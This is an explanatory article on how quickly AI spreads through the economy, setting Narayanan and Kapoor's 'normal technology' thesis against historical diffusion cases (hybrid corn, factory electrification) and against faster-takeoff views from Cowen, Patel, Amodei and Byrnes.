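# Diffusion bottlenecks in AI adoption, and whether takeoff forecasts account for them

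## What adoption, diffusion and takeoff mean

The diffusion of a technology is its spread from its first users to the wider society. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers have studied the process since the mid-twentieth century, in seed corn, farm machinery, medicines and television sets, and more recently in artificial intelligence. If a far more capable AI system existed tomorrow, some researchers think it would take decades to change the world outside the laboratory that built it, while others think it would take a few years or less. Part of this disagreement comes from vocabulary, because "adoption" can mean that a person has access to a system, has tried it once, or has reorganized their working day around it.

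### From invention to diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a set of terms in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods that extend what AI can do. Their example is large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text to produce text and computer code. *Innovation* is the making of products and applications from those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises. For a disruptive technology, that process may include new ways of organising firms, new norms and new laws. *Deployment* falls between innovation and adoption, and means making a system available to users, whether or not they use it. The *adoption lag* is the time from deployment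 until a given user, or a given share of users, starts using the technology.

The scheme adapts an older theory that the sociologist Everett Rogers made popular in 1962. In the third edition of his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), Rogers defined diffusion as the communication of an innovation through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. In this literature, an "innovation" is any idea, practice or object that people perceive as new. *Diffusion and Adoption of Innovations*, an encyclopedia article, attributes an innovation's rate of adoption to the characteristics that people perceive in it. Narayanan and Kapoor use "innovation" more narrowly, to mean turning a method into a product. They also give more weight to how an organisation must rearrange itself after it learns about a tool.

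An AI coding tool goes through each of these stages. The invention is a language model that can write code. Someone then builds a product around it, such as an editor in which the model reads a programmer's files and proposes changes. Deployment happens when the editor goes on sale. Adoption happens one decision at a time, as when a programmer installs the editor or a bank's security department permits it. Diffusion is under way once many have made that decision and their employers begin to change how they review code, whom they hire and what software they think is worth commissioning. Narayanan uses a similar example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the essay. He splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and gives a measure for each stage and the factors that slow it.

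| Stage | Coding example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities (invention) | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Products (innovation) | AI code editor | Uplift studies | The last stretch of product work; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption (diffusion) | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
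| Adaptation (diffusion) | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

An uplift study gives the product to professionals in realistic conditions and tests whether they work better with it. A benchmark tests the model alone on a fixed set of problems, so a record score is direct evidence about the top row of the table and only indirect evidence about the other rows. In a parallel example from law, a reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell describes a new language model as invention, a legal research tool that runs on it as innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers as diffusion.

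The stages also feed back into one another. Developers of self-driving cars had to test their systems in more varied conditions to improve them, but could expand to those conditions only as the systems became safer. This process took over two decades.

### Why deployment is not diffusion

A company can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish such a release from uptake, arguing that what matters is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They note that almost a year after OpenAI released the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

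By the same account, though, use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chose a model for the user. At least some of the lag came from people not bothering to pick a model from a menu, and one product decision removed that obstacle. Habits and office procedures may be harder to change. The example shows that use can lag far behind access, but it doesn't establish how long such a gap must last.

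Narayanan and Kapoor also offer an explanation for why AI adoption feels faster than that of earlier technologies, even to people who doubt that it is. A household that came to the internet in the 1990s waited for computer prices to fall, tried the web at work or at a friend's house, then bought a slow connection to a network with few sites. Price and scarcity spread these decisions over years, and people learned as they waited. With AI, the capability arrives all at once, and everyone who hears of a new use has to decide right away whether to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people usually decide against it. They accept that removing the deployment delay has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

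Counting users leaves out *intensity of use*, meaning how much adopters use a technology and for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, according to a survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor. Total use is the number of adopters multiplied by the average use per adopter, so a technology can have nearly all the users it will ever have while most of the growth in its use is still to come. An economist estimating a technology's effect on output needs to know total use and whether people are handing over important tasks or trivial ones.

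### The S-curve

Adoption usually follows an *S-curve*: slow at first, then fast, then level. The standard formula for it is the logistic function:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here N(t) is the number or share of adopters at time t. K is the ceiling, the level at which adoption settles, and it need not be 100%. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth coefficient r sets how steep the curve is and is measured per year if t is in years, and exp is the exponential function.

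The slope of the curve is rN(K − N)/K, so growth is proportional both to the adoption already achieved (N) and to the adoption still to come (K − N). Adoption grows slowly at first because few people are spreading the practice, speeds up until it reaches half of K, and then slows as fewer people are left to adopt it.

Adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. This follows from rearranging the formula as N/(K − N) = exp(r(t − t0)), where the left side is the ratio of those who have adopted to those who eventually will but have not yet. This ratio is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so it must grow 81-fold between the two dates. The elapsed time multiplied by r therefore equals the natural logarithm of 81, about 4.4. The rise takes ten years if r is 0.44 a year, a little over four if r is 1, and twenty-nine if r is 0.15.

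It is hard to tell from early data where such a curve will level off. While N is small, the logistic is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. On the ten-year curve, adoption at first doubles about every nineteen months. A technology that will level off at a fifth of the population can follow the same early path as one that will reach nearly everybody. A forecaster with only the first few points can estimate r tolerably well but needs other evidence to estimate K.

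### What sets the speed

The classic measurements of diffusion are of hybrid corn in the United States. Hybrid corn is bred by controlled crossing of inbred lines, and it yields about 15% to 20% more than the older open-pollinated varieties it replaced. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to its spread by state and by district, and compared places by when the curve began, how steep it was and where it levelled off. Sutch, an economist who later returned to the same data, says that every graduate programme in economics teaches the article.

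In Iowa, hybrid seed went from 6% of corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940, according to the Griliches dissertation on which the article was based. With a ceiling of 100%, those two points imply an r of about 1 a year. Farmers elsewhere adopted the seed more slowly, and some never switched completely. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a later summary for general readers, put the final level at close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but only 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

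Profit explained much of this variation. r was higher where hybrids added more bushels per acre and where farms had more acres of corn. Griliches reasoned that a larger stimulus brings a faster response and that, under uncertainty, a large advantage takes less time to notice than a small one. He also cited the economist Edwin Mansfield's work on diesel locomotives, mining machines and other industrial equipment, where relative profit and the size of the initial outlay accounted for most of the differences in adoption speed.

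Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, emphasized imitation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). In his model, the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. He tested it on sales of eleven consumer durables. The model has one coefficient for people who buy on their own initiative and another for people who copy others. When the first is very small, the adoption curve is nearly logistic, and the second takes the place of r. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, gives an average of 0.38 to 0.53 for the imitation coefficient. At those values, adoption takes roughly eight to twelve years to rise from 10% to 90%.

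The corn case has two further lessons for applying these numbers to AI. First, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. Donald Jones proposed the double cross, the breeding technique that made hybrid seed commercially practical, in 1918. Iowa reached 90% twenty-two years later, but only five years after 1935, when farmers could buy the seed in quantity. Most of the delay therefore came before farmers had much to decide. Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of "a method of inventing", since breeders had to develop suitable strains separately for each locality. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, and that wait was a lag in innovation, not in adoption by southern farmers. Second, the number of farmers who have tried a technology doesn't show how much they use it. Almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he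 tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried hybrids ran ahead of the share of corn land planted with them.

This work does not show that r is fixed. Griliches said in a later retrospective that he had not been entirely happy with a curve that explained adoption by the passage of time, and that he had tried an alternative in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability. His reservation applies more strongly to AI because developers keep improving the systems while people are still deciding whether to use them, so both r and K can change partway through adoption.

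### Two senses of takeoff

"Takeoff" has acquired two meanings in writing about AI, and a forecast of one is easily taken for a forecast of the other. A *capability takeoff* is a rapid rise in what the best AI systems can do. An *economic takeoff* is a rapid rise in output or economic growth caused by AI. (Marketing researchers use the word for something more modest, the point at which a new product's sales jump and stay up.)

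A capability takeoff is usually described as starting with *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, and leading to *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In principle, the whole loop could run inside one company without any outside adopters. An economic takeoff, however, needs other people or organisations to use the systems. It could also happen without a capability takeoff if firms quickly learned to make full use of existing systems.

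Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the connection between the two. They think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. They also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. But in a footnote to their guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI developers achieve recursive self-improvement.

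### The positions in dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that diffusion will take decades, as it did for electricity and computers, because people and institutions change at their own speed however good the models become. Others think uptake is slow only because of what the models still lack, and that a system able to do a whole job unaided would spread without the usual wait. Still others say adoption so far has been fast, though not instant. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the technology as spreading through the economy "incredibly quickly". Some think the average adopter matters little, since a few fast ones, such as the AI companies themselves, could be enough to change everything else. According to the race argument, which concerns superintelligence in particular, firms and countries would hurry to adopt it whatever the usual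 delays, because they would fear falling far behind their rivals if they refused.

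## The view that AI will take decades to change the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling, and their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI's eventual importance to that of electricity. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, and not like a separate species. They present the forecast as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. The journalist Derek Thompson, responding to the thesis in 2026, wrote that they expect AI to "fit inside the grooves dug by previous generations of technology".

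When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them turned to the essay for an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a misreading. They argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view, because they expect effects to arrive gradually even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticized Google for withholding the code and the prompt, but accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods.

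### A speed limit at every stage

The essay's main claim is that invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion each have their own speed limit, so faster progress at one stage does not remove the limits on the others.

The essay concedes that building products has become easier in some fields. Large language models made it almost trivial to build a translation program, and the game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess from little more than a description of the game. In other fields, turning a capable model into a usable product still takes work. In a 2024 post, Narayanan and Kapoor described an agent that books flights by making dozens of calls to a language model, each with an independent 2% chance of going wrong. With fifty calls, it would complete about 36% of bookings without an error (0.98⁵⁰). However, better models could remove this limit, because the unreliability is a fault of the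 technology.

Other limits apply to adoption and diffusion. People have to learn what a tool is good for and change their habits, which the guide describes as slow but fairly predictable. Changes to organisations and laws often need many parties to act together, and their timing is much harder to predict. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. The authors add that the parts of a job AI can do are often not the bottleneck, because earlier software has already sped them up. The remaining parts are slow because of regulation or some other outside constraint. They think competition in law and scientific research may even absorb the gain, as when both sides in a dispute use AI to produce more work for each other.

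A standard formula shows how much difference this can make. Suppose AI speeds up a share s of the work on a project by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as it did before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half the work on a project ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, so improvement beyond the tenfold speedup adds very little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this pattern across much of the economy.

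In this formula, if s stays at a half, no improvement in AI can do more than double the speed. But if better systems can take over more of the work, s rises, and at 95% the maximum speedup is twentyfold. The thesis therefore holds only if much of the slow work remains work that AI can't do or that people won't let it do.

### Safety in high-consequence work

The essay's first evidence concerns decisions that can badly hurt someone. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) studied the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. One example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The researchers listed about 50 such uses in areas including criminal justice, insurance and child protection.

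Narayanan and Kapoor later checked how old the methods on this list were. Most of the systems used regression, a statistical technique many decades old, with a small set of hand-picked features. Few used more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. The essay concludes that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation. It names safety as a major reason, because testers have more trouble anticipating how a complex model will behave in use.

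The list is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Wang and colleagues compiled it for a paper about whether such decisions are legitimate, not to measure a delay. It also doesn't show that newer methods would have been better. If an agency has a dozen facts about each person and the outcome is hard to predict, a transformer may do no better than a regression, in which case the agency loses nothing by keeping the old technique. A lag in adoption matters economically only when people are going without something that would help them.

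The essay's other example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, sold the tool as 76% to 83% accurate. Researchers then checked it against the records of 38,455 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Mind Matters (2021) reproduced the counts from their article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The tool flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, or 33%. It also flagged 6,128 patients who did not have sepsis, about seven false alarms for every correct one.

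Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to an error in how Epic trained the model. One of the inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The tool looked accurate in testing partly because it was picking up diagnoses doctors had already made. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when given only data from before patients had received treatment or tests.

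According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic objected that the researchers in the first study had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had used a different definition of sepsis, and had ignored two other studies of the product. Opinion about such tools has since become less negative. Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, cited two newer studies as strong signs that sepsis algorithms may be ready for use. Both authors work for the Mayo Clinic's technology arm.

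Even if the Epic sepsis model was as bad as its critics say, it is a weak example of a limit on how fast AI spreads, because hospitals adopted it anyway. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that more than half of American hospitals use it, and that it performs worse where patients have more sepsis, more cancer or more illnesses at once. Hospitals already had Epic's record software, so switching on one more feature took little effort. The case does give hospitals a good reason to adopt the next tool slowly.

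A better argument for the safety limit is that adoption is uneven within a single profession. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, many of them for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. Hospital deployments in 2026 include a lot of the same low-risk work. *The deployment has already happened* (2026), a newsletter post, reports that Kaiser Permanente has extended AI note-takers to forty hospitals. So AI use can be common in medicine while the riskiest decisions change very slowly. But the diagnosis figures predate the latest models, and one year's change is too little data to support a forecast about decades.

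Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks, partly because of regulation. They cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, and they take seriously the concern that such rules are already too burdensome. They also think governments "can and must" regulate new high-consequence uses. Their prediction is therefore partly a recommendation, and it would fail if governments chose not to regulate these uses.

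### Why self-improvement would not change the forecast

Many people who expect a rapid takeoff think recursive self-improvement would remove these obstacles. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay hardly mentions recursive self-improvement. They answered in their guide that the limits outside a system's technical design apply to building powerful AI as well as to deploying it. A system that could redesign itself overnight would still have to wait for clinical trials to finish, customers to trust it or legislatures to change laws.

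Outside constraints can limit how fast a product is developed. In self-driving cars, for example, developers have to go back and forth slowly between road testing and safety improvements. In his slides on the thesis, Narayanan says adoption happens "at human speed". When a product improves through use, slow adoption also slows its development.

This argument is strongest for tasks that depend on information that takes time to collect from the world, and weaker for tasks that a computer can practise and check by itself, such as mathematics and much of programming. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AlphaZero needed only computing power to surpass people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks resemble chess. A critic can agree and reply that AI research may be one of those few. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also argues that a handful of fast adopters would be enough.

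In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. New results could overturn that judgement more quickly than any other part of their position, but their argument about limits outside the technology doesn't depend on it. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. If every important limit lay outside the technology, that achievement would not be evidence about the speed of economic change, so the concession allows for some chance that a much better system could find ways around the obstacles, or that some of the obstacles were weaknesses in the technology all along. They also say that if they are wrong they will probably be wrong "wholesale", because their thesis rests on one account of how technology affects society.

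### How factories adopted electricity

The best-known historical example of a long delay is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised measured productivity.

In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine or water wheel turned an iron shaft that ran the length of the building near the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners built compact factories of several storeys to keep the shafts short, and they placed machines where the belts could reach them. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use, and repairs to the shaft stopped every machine connected to it.

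Electrification went through several steps:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The factory worked as before, and the gain was small.
2. They divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. This "group drive" wasted less power, since a group could stop when nobody needed it.
3. They gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement known as "unit drive". The shafts and belts could now go.
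4. With no shafts to hold up, they built lighter factories on a single floor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through the plant more easily, and workers could repair or extend one section while the rest kept running.

Most of the benefit came with the last step, which required new buildings as well as knowledge that nobody had at the start. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, factory owners in many industries had to experiment to learn how to organize production in the new plants. Workers ended up with more autonomy, and employers had to hire and train them differently.

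By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth then rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

These two points allow a rough comparison with hybrid corn. If the ceiling was 100%, a rise from 5% to 50% in twenty years implies a growth coefficient r of about 0.15 a year, and about thirty years to go from 10% to 90%. Hybrid corn in Iowa had an r of about 1. Farmers there could buy a bag of seed and plant it in the same field with much the same equipment, while a factory owner had to rebuild to get the full benefit. AI could spread through an industry in five years if using it is like planting a new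 seed, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more like rebuilding the factory.

Practical obstacles, rather than factory owners' reluctance, caused part of the forty-year delay. Electricity from central stations had to become cheap, and engineers had to develop suitable motors. Many owners also had steam-powered plants with years of life left, and David argued that scrapping them would have been unprofitable. The industries that electrified early tended to be growing fast and building new factories anyway.

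### Adoption lags across countries

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn produced the broadest set of estimates of how long countries take to adopt new technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn's average of 45 years is the estimated time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, whereas David's figures describe its spread among the factories of one country. The average covers both poor and rich countries, and technologies as different as steamships and the internet. It therefore doesn't imply that an American firm should expect to wait 45 years for a new technology.

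They also found that newer technologies reached countries faster than older ones. The lags had been shortening throughout the two centuries, starting well before computers. If they keep falling, the average of past lags will be too long for AI. AI companies can now offer a model in many countries on the day they release it.

Diffusion also depends on how much people use a technology once it arrives. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. A technology can therefore arrive quickly and still take a long time to bring benefits, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Comin and Mestieri were comparing countries, though, and did not estimate how long AI would take to spread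 within a rich one.

### Slow sectors and human bottlenecks

Some economists who don't dispute how good the models are reach a similar forecast based on the structure of the economy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Tyler Cowen (2025) writes that his optimism about the technology itself matches the weighted average of what he hears, often from people who work on it. But he guesses that AI will add only half a percentage point to annual economic growth.

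Cowen's first reason is the cost disease, described by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. When one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper, and people often spend a smaller share of their income on them. Industries that haven't improved, such as education and government, then take up a larger share. Total growth is roughly an average of growth in each industry, weighted by its share of spending. If an industry growing at 10% a year has a fifth of all spending and the rest of the economy grows at 1%, total growth is 2.8%. If the fast industry's share then falls to a tenth, total growth drops to 1.9%, although neither part of the economy has slowed down. Cowen also expects the slow sectors to adopt AI slowly, and suggested that a doubter in the AI industry could be convinced by sitting in on a university's faculty senate meeting.

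His second reason is human bottlenecks. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines still depends on how many the FDA can approve. Energy shortages or employees who hate AI can also be obstacles.

Cowen goes further with the "O-ring" model, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his version, a team's worst performer can set the level for everybody. In a team of people and very capable AI systems, the people will be the worst performers, so making the AI smarter will do little for the team. He notes that workers with higher IQs earn only modestly more, and takes this as a sign that extra intelligence doesn't raise output dramatically.

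The O-ring argument depends on people remaining on the team. Cowen makes an exception for specialized calculations in which the machine doesn't have to work with anyone. If that exception grew to cover whole jobs or whole firms, the human weak link would disappear, along with the limit it imposed. His wage evidence has a similar weakness because it comes from differences between people, who all work at about the same speed and cannot copy themselves.

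Cowen also says that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and that AI will spread faster. He notes that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, though he admits he can't satisfactorily explain why. That record should make forecasters wary of predicting 20%, but without a known cause, it is hard to tell when the pattern might end. His half a point would also add up, because an economy growing at 2.5% a year is about 16% larger after thirty years than one growing at 2%.

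In February 2026 the same dispute reached the financial markets. The trading firm Citadel Securities sent its clients a note, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), in reply to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, calls the essay a "highly speculative piece of financial fiction". Citadel Securities argues that commentators confuse AI's capabilities with its adoption. Even if AI can speed up its own improvement, the firm says, companies won't necessarily adopt it at an accelerating rate: "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." It expects adoption to follow the usual S-curve and level off as integration proves costly, regulators step in and the most profitable uses run out. It also cites survey data in which daily use of AI at work had been fairly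 stable, although such statistics are open to dispute.

The note's most distinctive argument is that the price of computing would slow adoption even if every manager were eager and no regulator objected. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than the world now uses. Demand would push up the price, and employers would keep people for tasks where computing cost more than their labour. The size of the slowdown depends on how much computing each task needs. The note acknowledges that algorithms may keep improving themselves, and an algorithm that does the same task with a tenth of the computing cuts the cost to a tenth. Energy and data centres would still limit automation, but at a higher level.

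*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a reply on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, accepts the firm's account of how existing institutions behave but questions what follows from it. It points out that very productive and far less productive firms already coexist in the same industry. If AI widens the gap enough, new firms could take customers from old ones that are slow to change. Surveys might then show that only a small proportion of workers rely heavily on AI, even though the firms employing them have a much larger share of the market. The author is tentative about this ("I dunno"). The history of electrification gives the idea some support, since new factories could use unit drive from the start, but it also gives a reason for caution, because the change still took decades.

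### How far the history carries over

One problem with the historical argument is the choice of cases. Writers on AI often cite electrification because its payoff was both large and late. The economist Paul Krugman thinks it is a good choice, since the example helped economists understand and predict the delayed payoff from information technology, but he would give equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology behind it, which suggests that a famous invention need not be the main source of growth. The boom that computers eventually brought in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early, which suggests that a long delay does not guarantee a long boom. Hybrid corn shows that a profitable technology can also spread very fast. A forecaster therefore has to explain why AI resembles one of these cases more than the others.

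Unlike electrification, AI doesn't require a new factory. A firm can give its employees a chatbot on the computers they already have, without waiting for a building to wear out. If old steam plants were the main cause of the delay, AI should spread much faster than electric motors did. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more weight on the other cause, the years owners spent experimenting to learn how an electric factory should work. A modern office's record systems, approval procedures and job descriptions are all designed for work done by people, so adding a chatbot to each desk may bring only limited gains, as connecting an electric motor to a steam factory's old shaft did.

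Even so, the two kinds of delay need not last equally long. A factory owner who chose a bad layout was stuck with it for years, whereas a software firm can try a new way of working and drop it within a week. Unlike electric motors, AI may also help with the reorganisation itself, for instance by writing the code that connects an old database to a new system. These differences are good reasons to expect a delay of less than forty years. They matter less where a firm must wait for a regulator, or where it takes several years to see whether a change has worked.

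Narayanan and Kapoor announced an analysis of diffusion speed in September 2025, and they are expanding their essay into a book for publication in 2027. They restated the argument in May 2026 in a reply to Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. They report that he agrees about jobs because economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that looked easy to automate. They also acknowledge that slow economic diffusion does not ensure that harmful uses will spread slowly, because someone who wants to misuse AI does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt it.

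The economic figures Thompson relies on fit a change that takes decades, but they would also fit the early years of a much faster one. Suppose that deep use of AI, the kind that comes with reorganized work, has reached 2% of its eventual level. Three years later, it would be at about 3% if it spread as slowly as factory electrification, or about 29% if it spread as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa. At 2%, the effects would not show up in national statistics on growth or unemployment in either case.

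## Whether slow uptake reflects weak models or real delay

The comparison with electricity treats AI as equipment that people have to learn to use. If an AI system could do a whole job, as an employee does, hiring might be a better comparison, and firms routinely hire people without rebuilding their factories. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls the usual talk of slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse. He thinks firms get little value from AI outside coding because the models lack abilities that most jobs need. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells its Claude models to such firms, thinks part of the delay is real but much shorter than it was for electricity.

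Patel thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he loosely defines as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, will arrive in the next decade or two. Amodei's hunch is that something comparable is only a few years away.

### An easier hire than a person

Patel argues that if the models really were like people running on a server, firms would adopt them much more readily than they hire people. Such an AI could read a firm's Slack messages and shared files in minutes, and it could acquire whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring would also carry less risk. Employers have trouble telling good applicants from bad ones, and a bad choice is expensive, but a firm that was happy with one AI worker could start another copy. Companies hire people despite these difficulties, so he expects they would spend trillions of dollars a year on human-like AI. They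 spend far less, and he infers that the models are far less capable than human workers.

Patel's main evidence that models lack an important human ability is how AI companies train them. The companies pay for practice environments in which a model learns to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, while a person needs no special training phase for each program. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this answer misses why people are useful. Building a separate training process for each small task, such as handling the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, wouldn't be worth the money, but a person can learn these tasks from a little feedback. He calls this ability continual learning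 and thinks AI may need another five to ten years to reach the human level.

Patel also thinks comparing a model with the median worker is misleading. He notes that the very best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in white-collar work, so a model that matches the median can add less value than its test scores suggest. By the same reasoning, he expects a sudden and very large effect once models match the best workers.

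The argument gives good reason to think that today's models are not AGI, but it doesn't show that diffusion lag is an excuse, because a model can fall well short of an employee and still be underused. Suppose current models could do a tenth of all office work, and firms used them for a hundredth. Weak models would then explain one tenfold shortfall, and slow adoption would explain another. Deciding between the two explanations requires knowing what the models could already do in the firms that aren't using them.

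### What a new employee brings

Patel's claim about reading a firm's records holds only if the AI can learn from them as a person would. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel gave Amodei the example of his own video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's preferences. Patel had also tried for years to build AI tools for himself. When he asked a model to choose the best clips from a transcript, it did perhaps a "seven-out-of-ten job", and he could not coach it to improve as he would an employee.

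Amodei answered that Anthropic rarely hears this complaint about coding. A new programmer might take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code at the start of each task. Patel thought coding was unusual because the code is a written record of the work. In many other jobs, some of what a newcomer has to learn isn't written down. If so, a model's fast reading saves much of the work of bringing AI into a software team, but much less of it elsewhere.

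A new employee also has a legal identity. An accountant can hold a licence, sign documents and be fired for negligence, but if an AI approves a bad loan, the bank has to decide which person is responsible. Most firms have a routine for giving new employees accounts and access to files, but they may have none for software that acts on its own. A more capable model would not by itself resolve these questions of responsibility and access. A firm could resolve much of this quickly by putting each AI under a named employee, as it might with a contractor. It would have to wait longer if the law required a licensed person to do the work.

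The claim about vetted copies is more convincing. A firm can vet a thousand copies of a model with one careful trial, whereas it would have to interview a thousand applicants separately. But if the trial misses a fault, every copy will have it, which is a reason to test a model for longer than a single recruit. Firms must also repeat at least some of the testing whenever they change to a new model.

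### The comparison with skilled immigrants

Patel supports his case with an argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. Byrnes tells anyone who thinks new technologies integrate slowly to consider how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" join an economy immediately. He says AGI will be able to do whatever they do. Unlike an electric motor, which does nothing until somebody finds a use for it, an immigrant looks for work, learns how things are done locally, and may start a business. AI with the same initiative would itself do much of the work of diffusion.

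Even highly skilled people don't always start work in a new country "immediately". *Skill-based immigration, economic integration, and economic performance*, an IZA World of Labor article, reports that highly skilled immigrants generally have better job prospects than immigrants admitted for family or humanitarian reasons. But it also finds "serious challenges to their economic integration" and recommends policies to help. A surgeon who moves to another country, for example, usually can't operate there until a medical authority recognises her training. Her skills haven't changed, so her wait is a real delay of the kind Patel discounts.

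Byrnes's argument is also about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) describes AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as found companies, carry out research and learn new skills. Byrnes says a current language model would "crash and burn" if asked to start a company and run it for years. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), after coding agents had improved, he said he hadn't installed one but believed the reports, and that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models could now do. He still expected them to have lasting weaknesses, especially on tasks unlike anything in their training data. His argument is therefore a reason to expect some future AI to diffuse fast, but it doesn't explain why firms use today's models as little as they do.

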